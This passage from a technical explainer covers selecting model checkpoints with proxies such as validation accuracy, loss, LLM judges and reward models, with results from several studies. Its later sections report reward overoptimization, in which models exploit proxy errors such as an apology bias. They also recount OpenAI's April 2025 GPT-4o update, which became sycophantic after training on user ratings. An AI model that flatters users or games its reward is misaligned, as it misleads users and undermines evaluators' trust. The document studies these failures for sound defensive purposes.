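| Selection rule | All validation questions instead of 32 | Compared with choosing by loss | Compared with the final checkpoint |
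|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Agreement among checkpoints | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Validation loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

More validation data improved the choice, and choosing by accuracy clearly beat choosing by loss. But the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy was on average no better than the final one. With only 32 validation questions, it was on average 0.31 points worse, although the interval for that difference includes zero. With all the validation questions, it beat the final checkpoint in nine of the 19 combinations of model, method and task, and did worse in the other ten.

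Checkpoint selection can gain so little from a spread of 3.5 points because most of that spread lies below the final checkpoint. Over the original 75 runs, the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy was on average only 0.97 points above the final one, and part of that lead was luck. The selection rule mainly avoided poor checkpoints, and keeping the final checkpoint also avoids them.

A recovery figure compares the proxy with a random choice, so it can be high even when the proxy does no better than keeping the last checkpoint. Suppose the ten checkpoints of a run have true accuracies of 46%, 48% and 50%, followed by seven at 52%. A random choice averages 50.8%. A proxy that always picks one of the last seven gains 1.2 points over a random choice and recovers 100% of the possible gain, but it gains nothing over keeping the last checkpoint.

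The validation sets were also small for detecting differences of this size. If two checkpoints disagree on 10% of questions, the difference between their scores on 305 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points. It would take 16,000 questions to reduce the standard error to 0.25 points, which would make a true difference of 0.5 points reasonably clear.

Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 12 new runs with commonsense questions, using a procedure they fixed before training. Choosing by accuracy did 0.87 points better with 1,024 validation questions than with 32, but it beat the final checkpoint by only 0.09 points (−0.06 to 0.22). When they used 1,024 new validation questions for 12 of the existing math runs, the gain over the final checkpoint was 0.35 points (−0.36 to 1.34), so a useful gain remains possible there. They treat the intervals that include zero as inconclusive and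 do not claim that selection is useless.

These experiments favored selection in one respect, because the proxy measured almost the same thing as the target. A judge that scores customer emails has the same sampling error plus errors of its own. On the other hand, the final checkpoint may be a worse default in less stable runs. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* describes training with rewards as highly unstable, with large differences even between nearby checkpoints. It covers three models with at most 1 billion parameters and ten checkpoints per run.

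Even there, choosing a checkpoint by reward on held-out validation questions was not clearly better than taking the last one. For models trained on grade-school math, it beat the last checkpoint in six of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The paper's own method, which averages the training rewards on the questions where the model was least certain, did so in eight. Each model had three training runs, and many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The benchmarks were also harder than the validation questions, so the best checkpoint on those may not have been the best on the benchmarks.

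### Same-item optimism

Chang and colleagues also measured the winner's curse on real checkpoints. For each of the original 75 runs, they randomly split the test questions in half 200 times. Each time, they chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, then compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves.

| Questions | Gain over the final checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Half used for the choice | +1.33 points (0.92 to 1.80) |
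| Other half | +0.05 points (−0.22 to 0.34) |

About 96% of the apparent gain disappeared on the other questions. Chang and colleagues call this 1.29-point drop same-item optimism. It can arise without any real differences between checkpoints. If eleven equally good checkpoints answer 660 questions and each pair disagrees on 10% of them, the highest scorer will appear to beat the last checkpoint by about 1.4 points on average.

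The rule based on agreement gained 0.28 points on the half of the questions used to choose the checkpoint and lost 0.03 on the other half. Its gain on the first half was less inflated, probably because the rule never uses the correct answers and so cannot directly favor a checkpoint that happened to get those questions right.

Chang and colleagues connect their results to Cawley and Talbot (2010), who described the problem for machine learning in general. Choosing among candidates with a finite dataset can overfit that dataset, much as training can. The choice may then be poor, and a performance estimate from the same data will be too high. Testing the chosen candidate on new questions corrects the estimate but doesn't improve the choice.

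Comparisons between training methods can have the same bias. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions about images, using example solutions with unnecessary steps removed. Their best method reached 50.0% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for training on the original examples. Both results come from the checkpoint at step 600. For their best method, they chose that checkpoint after testing four on the same questions they used for the comparison, but for the original examples they tested only one. Part of the advantage may therefore be same-item optimism.

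### Validation loss as a selection signal

Validation loss takes little compute to measure because the model does not have to generate answers. It is based on the probability the model assigns to each word of a reference answer, so it can get worse while the model's own answers get better. Suppose ten questions have two possible answers each. An early checkpoint assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on eight questions and 0.4 on two. It gets 80% right, with an average loss of 0.59. A later checkpoint assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on nine questions but only 0.001 on the last. It gets 90% right, but its average loss rises to 0.74 because the one confident mistake adds so much.

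This may explain why choosing by loss did worse than keeping the final checkpoint in Chang and colleagues' runs. It still did worse, by 0.57 points (0.04 to 1.15), when they kept only every fourth checkpoint.

The agents in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* show the same pattern. Choosing their checkpoints by loss would have given scores 2.1 to 6.7 points below the best checkpoint's. These gaps are slightly too large, because the best checkpoint was chosen on the same questions used to measure them. In the run with the 6.7-point gap, shown in the table above, the last five checkpoints average 6.3 points more than the first, so most of the gap is real. However, keeping the last checkpoint would have avoided nearly all of it. Over the paper's 12 runs that trained only on complete demonstrations, the last checkpoint was on average 0.3 points below the best, and in six of them it was the best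 or tied for best.

Chen and colleagues report a case where the last checkpoint was a poor choice. They tested four checkpoints for each of three edited training sets. In all three runs, the loss was lowest at step 600.

| Edit to the training examples | Step 200 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,396 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ends removed | 47.9% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 45.1% |
| Parallel steps also merged | 47.7% | 47.7% | 47.9% | 48.1% |
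| Parallel steps merged more freely | 46.6% | 46.9% | 47.2% | 47.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that loss would have picked the best checkpoint in the first run but a poor one in the other two. The evidence for the other two is weak. The percentages come from about 1,100 questions, so even if two checkpoints differed on only 10% of them, the standard error of their difference would be about 1 point, which is larger than the increases of 0.4 and 0.7 points after step 600. Three equally good checkpoints would also appear in rising order one time in six. The first run's fall of 4.9 points is much harder to attribute to chance, and the checkpoint with the lowest loss in that run was far better than the last one.

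Loss can also work well in pretraining. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) compares the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss to the most accurate checkpoint of the same run. The difference in accuracy averaged only 0.6 points when a model trained on both Arabic and English, but it was 2.1 points with Arabic alone and 1.8 with English alone. In 84% of the single-language cases, accuracy peaked after the loss reached its minimum. A likely reason is that the data in one language was limited, so the model began to memorize it while its ability was still improving, as in fine-tuning.

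The same paper gives correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between the accuracy of the lowest-loss checkpoint and the peak accuracy. These appear to be correlations across runs, including runs with models of different sizes. They show that runs with high accuracy at one of these checkpoints tend to have high accuracy at the other, but always keeping the last checkpoint might give an equally high correlation. The gaps between the two accuracies within each run are better evidence, though they are somewhat too large because the peak is the highest of several noisy scores.

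In preference optimization, loss has been a poor guide to which training settings work best. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They varied the learning rate and β, which controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The rank correlation between low loss and good results was only 0.18 on chat benchmarks and 0.10 on tests with fixed answers.

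On the chat benchmarks, the setting with the lowest loss was on average 62% of the way from the best setting to the worst. A random choice would average about halfway if the results were evenly spread. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst one.

This is only indirect evidence about checkpoints, because each candidate was a separate run. The DPO loss also depends on β, so losses are hard to compare between runs with different β values. This problem doesn't arise among checkpoints of one run, which all have the same β. But even among runs with the same β, the rank correlation between loss and overall results ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model's size.

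In the same experiments, the overall ranking of the settings after about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, so differences between settings can last. A difference that persists is more likely to be real than one that appears at a single checkpoint. However, two settings can differ consistently even if the late checkpoints within each run are indistinguishable.

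### Consistent choices by a judge

For open-ended answers, a team has to rely on a judge, and the judge may choose a different checkpoint each time. *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking* (Xu, Li and Salas, 2026), a study from Meta, measured how often this happens with a model that answers questions about images. An LLM judge either scored each checkpoint's answer separately, ranked the answers of four to six checkpoints together, or compared two finalists at a time. The researchers repeated the selection on random subsets of 500 to 800 examples drawn from about 2,400.

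| Judge's task | How consistently the same checkpoint came first | Average confidence in the order of two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer separately | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Rank several answers together | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Compare pairs of finalists | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The confidence is the share of subsets in which the leading checkpoint of a pair stayed ahead. With separate scores, the winner depended heavily on which examples were in the subset. Ranking the answers together made the choice much more consistent and separated the checkpoints more clearly. For example, the checkpoint from step 2,000 beat the one from step 12,000 in 57% of comparisons based on separate scores and in 69% based on joint rankings. The result for pairs is not directly comparable with the other two because the judge compared only the finalists. A choice among fewer candidates is easier to repeat.

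The quality of the examples also mattered. Many of the original images contained text that people could not read, so nobody could verify the answers. After the researchers removed these images, the share of checkpoint pairs that changed order between subsets fell from 32.5% to 11.2%.

All these figures probably overstate how consistent the choice would be on entirely new examples, because two random subsets of 650 from the same 2,400 examples share about 27% of their examples. The experiment also does not isolate the judge's own randomness, because the subsets are not identical. Isolating it would require repeated verdicts on the same answers.

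A judge can give consistent results across repeated evaluations and still disagree with people. For example, a judge that picks the checkpoint with the longest answers would make the same choice every time, even if people preferred another checkpoint. Showing the judge the answers together could make this bias more consistent, because differences in length would be easier to detect.

The earlier model of proxy error makes this precise. Leave out the shared error, which cancels, and divide the rest into D, the judge's lasting bias toward or against a checkpoint, and N, the noise that changes with each evaluation. If all the parts are independent, then

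correlation between two evaluations = (var(Q) + var(D)) / (var(Q) + var(D) + var(N))

correlation with true quality = √(var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(D) + var(N)))

A lasting bias raises the correlation between repeated evaluations but lowers their correlation with true quality. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 point for quality, 2 points for bias and 0.5 points for noise. Two evaluations then have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, but each has a correlation of only 0.44 with true quality. Consistency sets an upper limit on validity but no lower limit. The correlation with quality can't exceed the square root of the correlation between evaluations.

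Separate scores had low consistency in the Meta study, which is a good reason to distrust a choice based on one such evaluation. Joint rankings were more consistent, which removes that objection but does not show that the judge chose the better checkpoint. Xu, Li and Salas conclude that their full procedure, which also sends uncertain cases to people, agrees best with human judgment, but they give no figure for that agreement.

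A second judge provides a somewhat stronger check, because the two may have different biases. Mahadik and colleagues had two judges from different companies rank nine DPO settings for each model size. For the four larger models, the two judges' rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. As Mahadik and colleagues point out, this makes it unlikely that one judge's peculiarities determined the ranking, but it does not rule out biases that both judges share. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.27, so at least one ranking must have been a poor guide to quality.

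## When the run was trained on the same proxy or a similar one

Many teams use a proxy during training as well as afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge or reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If a team trains its email model this way and then uses the same judge to choose among ten checkpoints, the judge's errors will tend to favor the later ones.

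### How training changes the proxy's error

An answer can score high because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and training reinforces it either way. If the judge overrates apologies, an email with an apology scores slightly higher than an equally good email without one, so the model apologizes a little more often after each update. Its score keeps rising even if customers get tired of the apologies.

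In the earlier statistical model, the candidate-specific error was as likely to favor one checkpoint as another, but here it grows with training. In a hypothetical run, the quality of checkpoint t is 2t − 0.2t² points above the starting model's, and the judge's error is 0.15t². The proxy score is their sum, 2t − 0.05t².

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
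| True quality | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Judge's error | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 15.0 |
| Proxy score | 2.0 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 10.2 | 12.8 | 15.0 |

The proxy score rises at every checkpoint, but quality peaks at the fifth and returns to its starting level by the tenth. Picking the highest score therefore selects the tenth checkpoint, which is the worst one. A random choice would be 3.3 points better on average, so recovery is −194%. Validating the judge on the first few checkpoints would not reveal the problem, because Kendall's tau between proxy and quality is 1 among the first five checkpoints and −1 among the last five.

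More test prompts don't help either, because they reduce only random noise. They make the team more certain to pick the tenth checkpoint. With very few prompts, noise would sometimes put an earlier, better checkpoint first.

Selecting with a different proxy helps only if its errors differ from those of the training proxy. The two may share errors if a team trains with a reward model that learned from a judge's verdicts and then selects with that judge, or if two separately built proxies both overrate long answers. Suppose the selecting judge has some fraction of the training judge's error and no other errors.

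| Fraction of the training judge's error | Checkpoint chosen | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5th | 5.0 |
| 25% | 6th | 4.8 |
| 50% | 8th | 3.2 |
| 75% | 10th | 0.0 |

In this run, a second judge with a quarter of the first judge's error does little harm, but one with three quarters of that error picks the same checkpoint as the first.

### The 2022 experiments with a synthetic target

Overoptimization means raising a proxy so far that the target starts to fall. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every stage of many runs would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the target. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labeled by the gold model. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies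 and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

They compared two methods, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. To measure how far each had moved a model from its starting point, they used the KL divergence. This is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer is than under the starting model. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.6 for 4 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score, measured from the starting model:

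best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimization counteracts that initial gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

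With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The invented run's quality follows this curve, with α = 2, β = 0.2 and d equal to the checkpoint number. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, because independent noise (regressional Goodhart) can't explain it. For example, longer answers may always be better in the proxy's training data. Past some length, extra length stops helping, but the proxy still scores longer answers higher.

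### What the curves imply for stopping

In these experiments, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so checkpoints saved at regular intervals would be about evenly spaced along the curve. The best checkpoint is near the peak, but locating the peak requires α and β, which come from the gold score. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so it doesn't show when the peak has been passed.

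A few measurements of the target can give a rough estimate of where the gold score peaks. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score divided by d is a straight line when plotted against log d, so two checkpoints are enough to draw it. Suppose human ratings are 3.4 points above the starting model's at d = 2 and 3.9 points above at d = 5. Then β is about 1.0, α is about 2.4 and the peak is at d = 4. However, if the second rating were off by half a point, the estimated peak would move to 3.4 or 4.9. The method also assumes that the curve describes human ratings of this run.

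Other results in the paper affect where a team should stop:

- Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.
- Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at nearly the same KL divergence, so a stopping distance found with a small model may also suit a larger one. The researchers tested only these two sizes.
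- Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, so a stopping distance from one method does not apply to the other.
- A penalty on KL divergence, which many developers add to keep a model near its starting point, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance, though this may depend on the training settings.

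Training a new proxy on fresh data partway through should also help. If α and β stay the same and the rounds' distances add up, dividing the run into k equal rounds, each with a new proxy, would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k. At the distance where a single round would peak, two rounds would give a 69% higher gold score than one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derived this formula but did not test it.

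Overoptimization also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and similar methods, which train directly on preference pairs. The paper used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A correction for answer length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

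In all of this work, the gold score comes from a model. That model may share some of the proxy's errors, including ones that people would notice. If so, true quality peaks earlier than the gold score does.

### Overoptimization in recent runs

Quality can fall very early in a run. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model tested at three checkpoints on 84 held-out questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. With so few questions, the margin of error on that drop is about 15 percentage points, so accuracy probably fell, but by an uncertain amount. The KL divergence was only 0.007 at step 45. A team therefore can't assume that a checkpoint is safe because it comes early or has changed little.

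This proxy rewarded the model for avoiding a definite answer. Accuracy fell on all 16 legal tasks, and so did the share of answers in the required format. Counting the answers that reached a conclusion would have revealed the problem without anyone having to judge their quality.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case of the apology problem, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses with apologies, and this led to overoptimization. The trained model's internal activations differed clearly between overoptimized and normal responses. The paper proposes feeding these activations to the reward model and updating it during training, so that the trained model cannot keep exploiting a fixed pattern.

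A proxy can also lead training to make pointless changes by scoring equally good answers differently. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) calls this oversensitivity and reduces it by grouping similar rewards. For example, "red" and "green" are equally good when a user asks for a color of the rainbow. If a reward model scores "red" higher, training makes "red" more common, and later checkpoints score higher without giving better answers.

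### Selecting by the training reward on held-out prompts

One way to choose a checkpoint is to apply the training reward to new prompts. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for models learning to understand implied meaning, such as inferring that a town is dirty when someone says it "is a chimney." The original model wrote the training questions and reference answers, then judged answers during reinforcement learning. For each new answer, the judge was asked whether it was correct and gave probabilities for "yes" and "no." The answer counted as correct if the probability of "yes" exceeded that of "no" by more than 0.8.

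Park and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every update, up to about 94 per run. They generated a new set of questions, 100 for each of six types of implied meaning, and removed any that appeared in training. They then kept the checkpoint with the most answers the judge counted as correct, choosing the later one in a tie. They point out that this score is the training reward computed on held-out data.

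With this method, a checkpoint gains nothing from memorizing its training questions, because it is scored on new ones, and the fixed rule prevents the researchers from picking whichever checkpoint does best on the final benchmarks. But the judge makes the same kinds of errors on new questions. If training has taught the model to write wrong answers that the judge accepts, those answers will raise the held-out score too.

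Park and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with people's on 100 answers and found 80% agreement. Their figures imply that the judge accepted 50 of the answers, and that people considered 11 of those wrong or too unclear to accept. They did this check before reinforcement learning, so it could not show whether such answers became more common during training. A similar check on answers from late checkpoints would be more informative.

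Results on four separate benchmarks are somewhat reassuring. On the three with answer keys, the full method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by an average of 5.5 percentage points, so the selected checkpoint was not badly overoptimized. Most of that gain came from the supervised training before reinforcement learning. Over three repeated runs, reinforcement learning changed the average accuracy by +1.4, +0.9 and −0.3 points. The results do not show that selecting a checkpoint helped, since the last one might have done equally well.

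### Why pairwise accuracy is not enough

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its pairwise accuracy on answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether this accuracy predicts the results of optimization. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. They then optimized Llama 3 8B against every model, using either best-of-n or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each proxy, they calculated the gain in gold reward as a share of the gain from optimizing the gold reward directly.

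Accuracy had a Kendall's tau of 0.66 with this measure for best-of-n and 0.47 for PPO. Assuming no ties, this means the more accurate of two proxies led to the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different results.

Rare, large errors are one possible reason. Suppose a reward model gives a huge score to any answer containing a phrase that the starting model writes once in 1,000 answers. This error barely affects the reward model's accuracy on the test pairs, but reinforcement learning can make the phrase appear in every answer.

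Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test compared top answers with average ones, but for best-of-n, comparing average answers with poor ones worked better. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO changes the model more, so it needs a proxy that remains accurate among good answers. Choosing among late checkpoints is similar, because the obviously bad answers have mostly disappeared by then.

### Reward variance

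Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this matters for training because it affects reward variance, the variance of the rewards for a model's own answers to a prompt. If all the likely answers get nearly the same reward, an update does little to favor one over another.

Consider a simplified model that chooses among four equally likely answers, where A is the best, followed by B, C and D.

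| Answer | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.503 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.502 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.501 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.500 | 0.2 |

The first reward model orders all six pairs correctly, while the second gets only three right. But in this simple case, the update to an answer's underlying score is proportional to

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

For A, this is 0.0004 with the first reward model and 0.17 with the second, about 450 times as much. The model therefore learns to choose A much faster with the second. Multiplying the first reward model's rewards by a large number would fix this example. But in practice, a reward model can have well-spread scores overall and still give nearly equal scores to the answers that a particular model tends to write.

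Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The minimum applies to raising the true reward as well as the proxy. They also prove, for a simplified type of model, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. Because the proofs assume exact gradients and very small updates, Razin and colleagues also tested the idea on real language models.

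In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B and used a large reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of answers from Pythia and from other models. They made a sixth from the true reward by shrinking the differences between scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
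|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward was perfectly accurate but raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, and the compressed one was designed to separate accuracy from variance, so the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful.

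Accuracy matters more in longer runs. With an inaccurate proxy, the true reward leveled off sooner and could fall. Training on reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but not on Pythia's own worked poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. The proxy trained only on other models' answers was the most accurate of the five on those answers (76%) but the least accurate on Pythia's (59%). Choosing a proxy by its accuracy on answers from many models would therefore have led to the wrong choice for this run.

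Reward variance matters for training but not for picking one of several answers. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, which depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. Choosing a checkpoint also depends on the size of the reward differences, because a checkpoint's score is an average over prompts. A reward model that orders every pair of answers correctly can still score the wrong checkpoint higher if it exaggerates small differences on some prompts and understates large ones on others.

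### Testing reward models by the models they produce

The most direct test of a reward model is to train with it and evaluate the resulting model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this with human votes. Nine leading reward models each scored 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers turned each reward model's scores into preference pairs, trained a copy of Llama on them with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes on the copies through Chatbot Arena. The copies scored between 1172 and 1216, compared with 1178 for the original. Four scored slightly below the original, but within the margin of error.

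Frick and colleagues then checked which earlier measurements would have predicted these scores. Pairwise accuracy on human votes was the best predictor. How well a reward model ranked 20 well-known language models was almost uncorrelated with the final scores. A proxy's success at ranking separate models therefore did not indicate how useful it was for improving a single one, which is close to the question of whether it can pick the best checkpoint.

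One reason is that averaging hides errors on individual answers. Frick and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge. It ranked the 20 models with a tau of 0.91 but agreed with voters on only 66% of individual comparisons. When a reward model labels the training pairs for DPO, each of its errors goes into the training data.

Nine reward models provide limited evidence. With so few, a measured correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.66 to 0.66. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their own benchmark, which gives an interval of about 0.22 to 0.95. They also compared many measures on the same nine results, so the best one probably looks more predictive than it is. A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the final score better than its average across categories did. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

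The same paper shows overoptimization without a synthetic gold model, on programming problems where a program checked whether each answer was correct. As the number of candidate answers rose toward 32, many reward models began choosing correct answers less often.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one good answer among four for most of its 1,865 prompts. Scores on the benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-n results but predicted performance after PPO less well. Performance after PPO could drop significantly if the reward model and the trained model had different base models. Malik and colleagues therefore warn against simply taking the highest-scoring reward model.

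*RM-Bench* (2024) also found that higher benchmark scores went with better best-of-n results in code and math. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, scores on a benchmark that compares one correct solution with many wrong ones correlated strongly with the results of optimization, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated only weakly. Even a benchmark built for the purpose can give unreliable rankings. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, while the two benchmarks it was compared with reached at most 0.14.

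*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim et al., 2025) recommends measuring overoptimization to help design benchmarks, but not making low overoptimization the goal. A reward model that gives every answer the same score would never cause overoptimization, but it would not improve the model trained on it either.

Better reward models often produce better language models, especially when the reward models differ greatly in quality. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) trained a model with PPO using four reward models of about 7 billion parameters each.

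| Reward model | Accuracy on mixed test pairs | Trained model's score on mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | −8.5 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | −8.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | −7.7 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | −7.5 |

The order is the same in both columns. But on prompts about helpfulness alone, the model trained with Pythia scored higher (−7.2) than the one trained with Starling (−7.5), although Starling was more accurate there too. The scores for the trained models also came from a reward model, which may share errors with the four in the experiment.

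*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models trained to be robust to changes in their inputs led to better outputs, which won up to 59% of comparisons with those obtained using a standard reward model. Frick and colleagues compared only leading reward models, so the differences in accuracy were smaller and other factors could outweigh them more easily. Accuracy is thus a poor way to choose between two good reward models, though it can rule out a bad one.

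### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how a training signal can reappear in the tests used to approve a model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

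OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, such ratings can favor agreeable responses, and the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, results looked good in both automatic evaluations and a small A/B test, in which some users received the new model. OpenAI's usual measures in A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

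So part of the A/B test probably measured the same kind of feedback the model had trained on. If users tend to reward agreement, a more agreeable model will get better ratings in both training and testing, and adding more users to the test won't correct this. Human feedback can therefore have the same problem as a judge's scores when it measures only whether users liked a response.

The case is not a clean experiment. OpenAI was deciding whether to replace an existing model, not choosing among checkpoints, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report how much the thumbs data contributed to the A/B result.

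Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company chose to trust the positive results from users over the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to the process and committed to blocking a release over behavior problems even when A/B results look good.

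## How to validate a proxy before selecting with it

A team can test whether its judge picks good checkpoints by using training runs that have already finished. People compare the checkpoints from those runs, the judge scores the same checkpoints, and the team works out how good the judge's choices would have been. The test has to match the real decision closely, because a judge can do well on one set of candidates and badly on another.

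### The decision and the target

The team with the email model has to decide which of ten checkpoints to release. Without a judge, the team would release the last one, so the judge's pick has to be better than that. The target could be the preferences of the customer service staff who will send the emails, on prompts taken from recent customer messages.

Before collecting any data, the team should write down the smallest improvement it cares about and the result that would convince it to use the judge. If it sets these criteria after seeing the data, it can probably find some measure on which the judge looks good.

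### Past runs as test cases

The candidates should come from past runs that resemble future ones in base model, training method, data quantity and checkpoint spacing. A judge that correctly ranks checkpoints from supervised runs may fail on reinforcement learning runs, where training can exploit the judge's errors.

The number of runs matters more than the number of checkpoints or prompts, because the run is the unit of replication. Suppose the answers in one run get longer over time and the judge overrates length. The judge will then misorder many pairs of checkpoints from that run for the same reason, so the 45 pairs formed by ten checkpoints are not 45 independent tests of the judge. Adding prompts would make the estimate of the judge's performance on this run more precise, but would help little in predicting its performance on the next run.

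Some runs are too similar to count as independent evidence. The 60 math runs in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* came from only 19 configurations, and runs within a configuration differed only in their random seed. Chang and colleagues therefore resampled whole configurations, not individual runs, 20,000 times to calculate confidence intervals. Their 12 commonsense runs covered only four configurations, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would.

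The team should leave out checkpoints it would never release, such as those from before the model learned the required format. Obviously bad answers inflate the overall correlation. In Landesberg's data, enough of them raised it to 0.89, although the judge was no better at separating similar answers. The rule for leaving out checkpoints should not depend on the scores in the study. For example, the team could drop every checkpoint saved during the first epoch.

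### Blind comparisons by people

For each pair of checkpoints, raters compare answers to the same prompts. They should see the answers in random order, without knowing which checkpoint produced which. Using five checkpoints per run requires comparing only ten pairs, while using ten requires 45. But choosing the best of five is also easier than choosing the best of ten, so a team that validates the judge on sets of five should also use it on sets of five.

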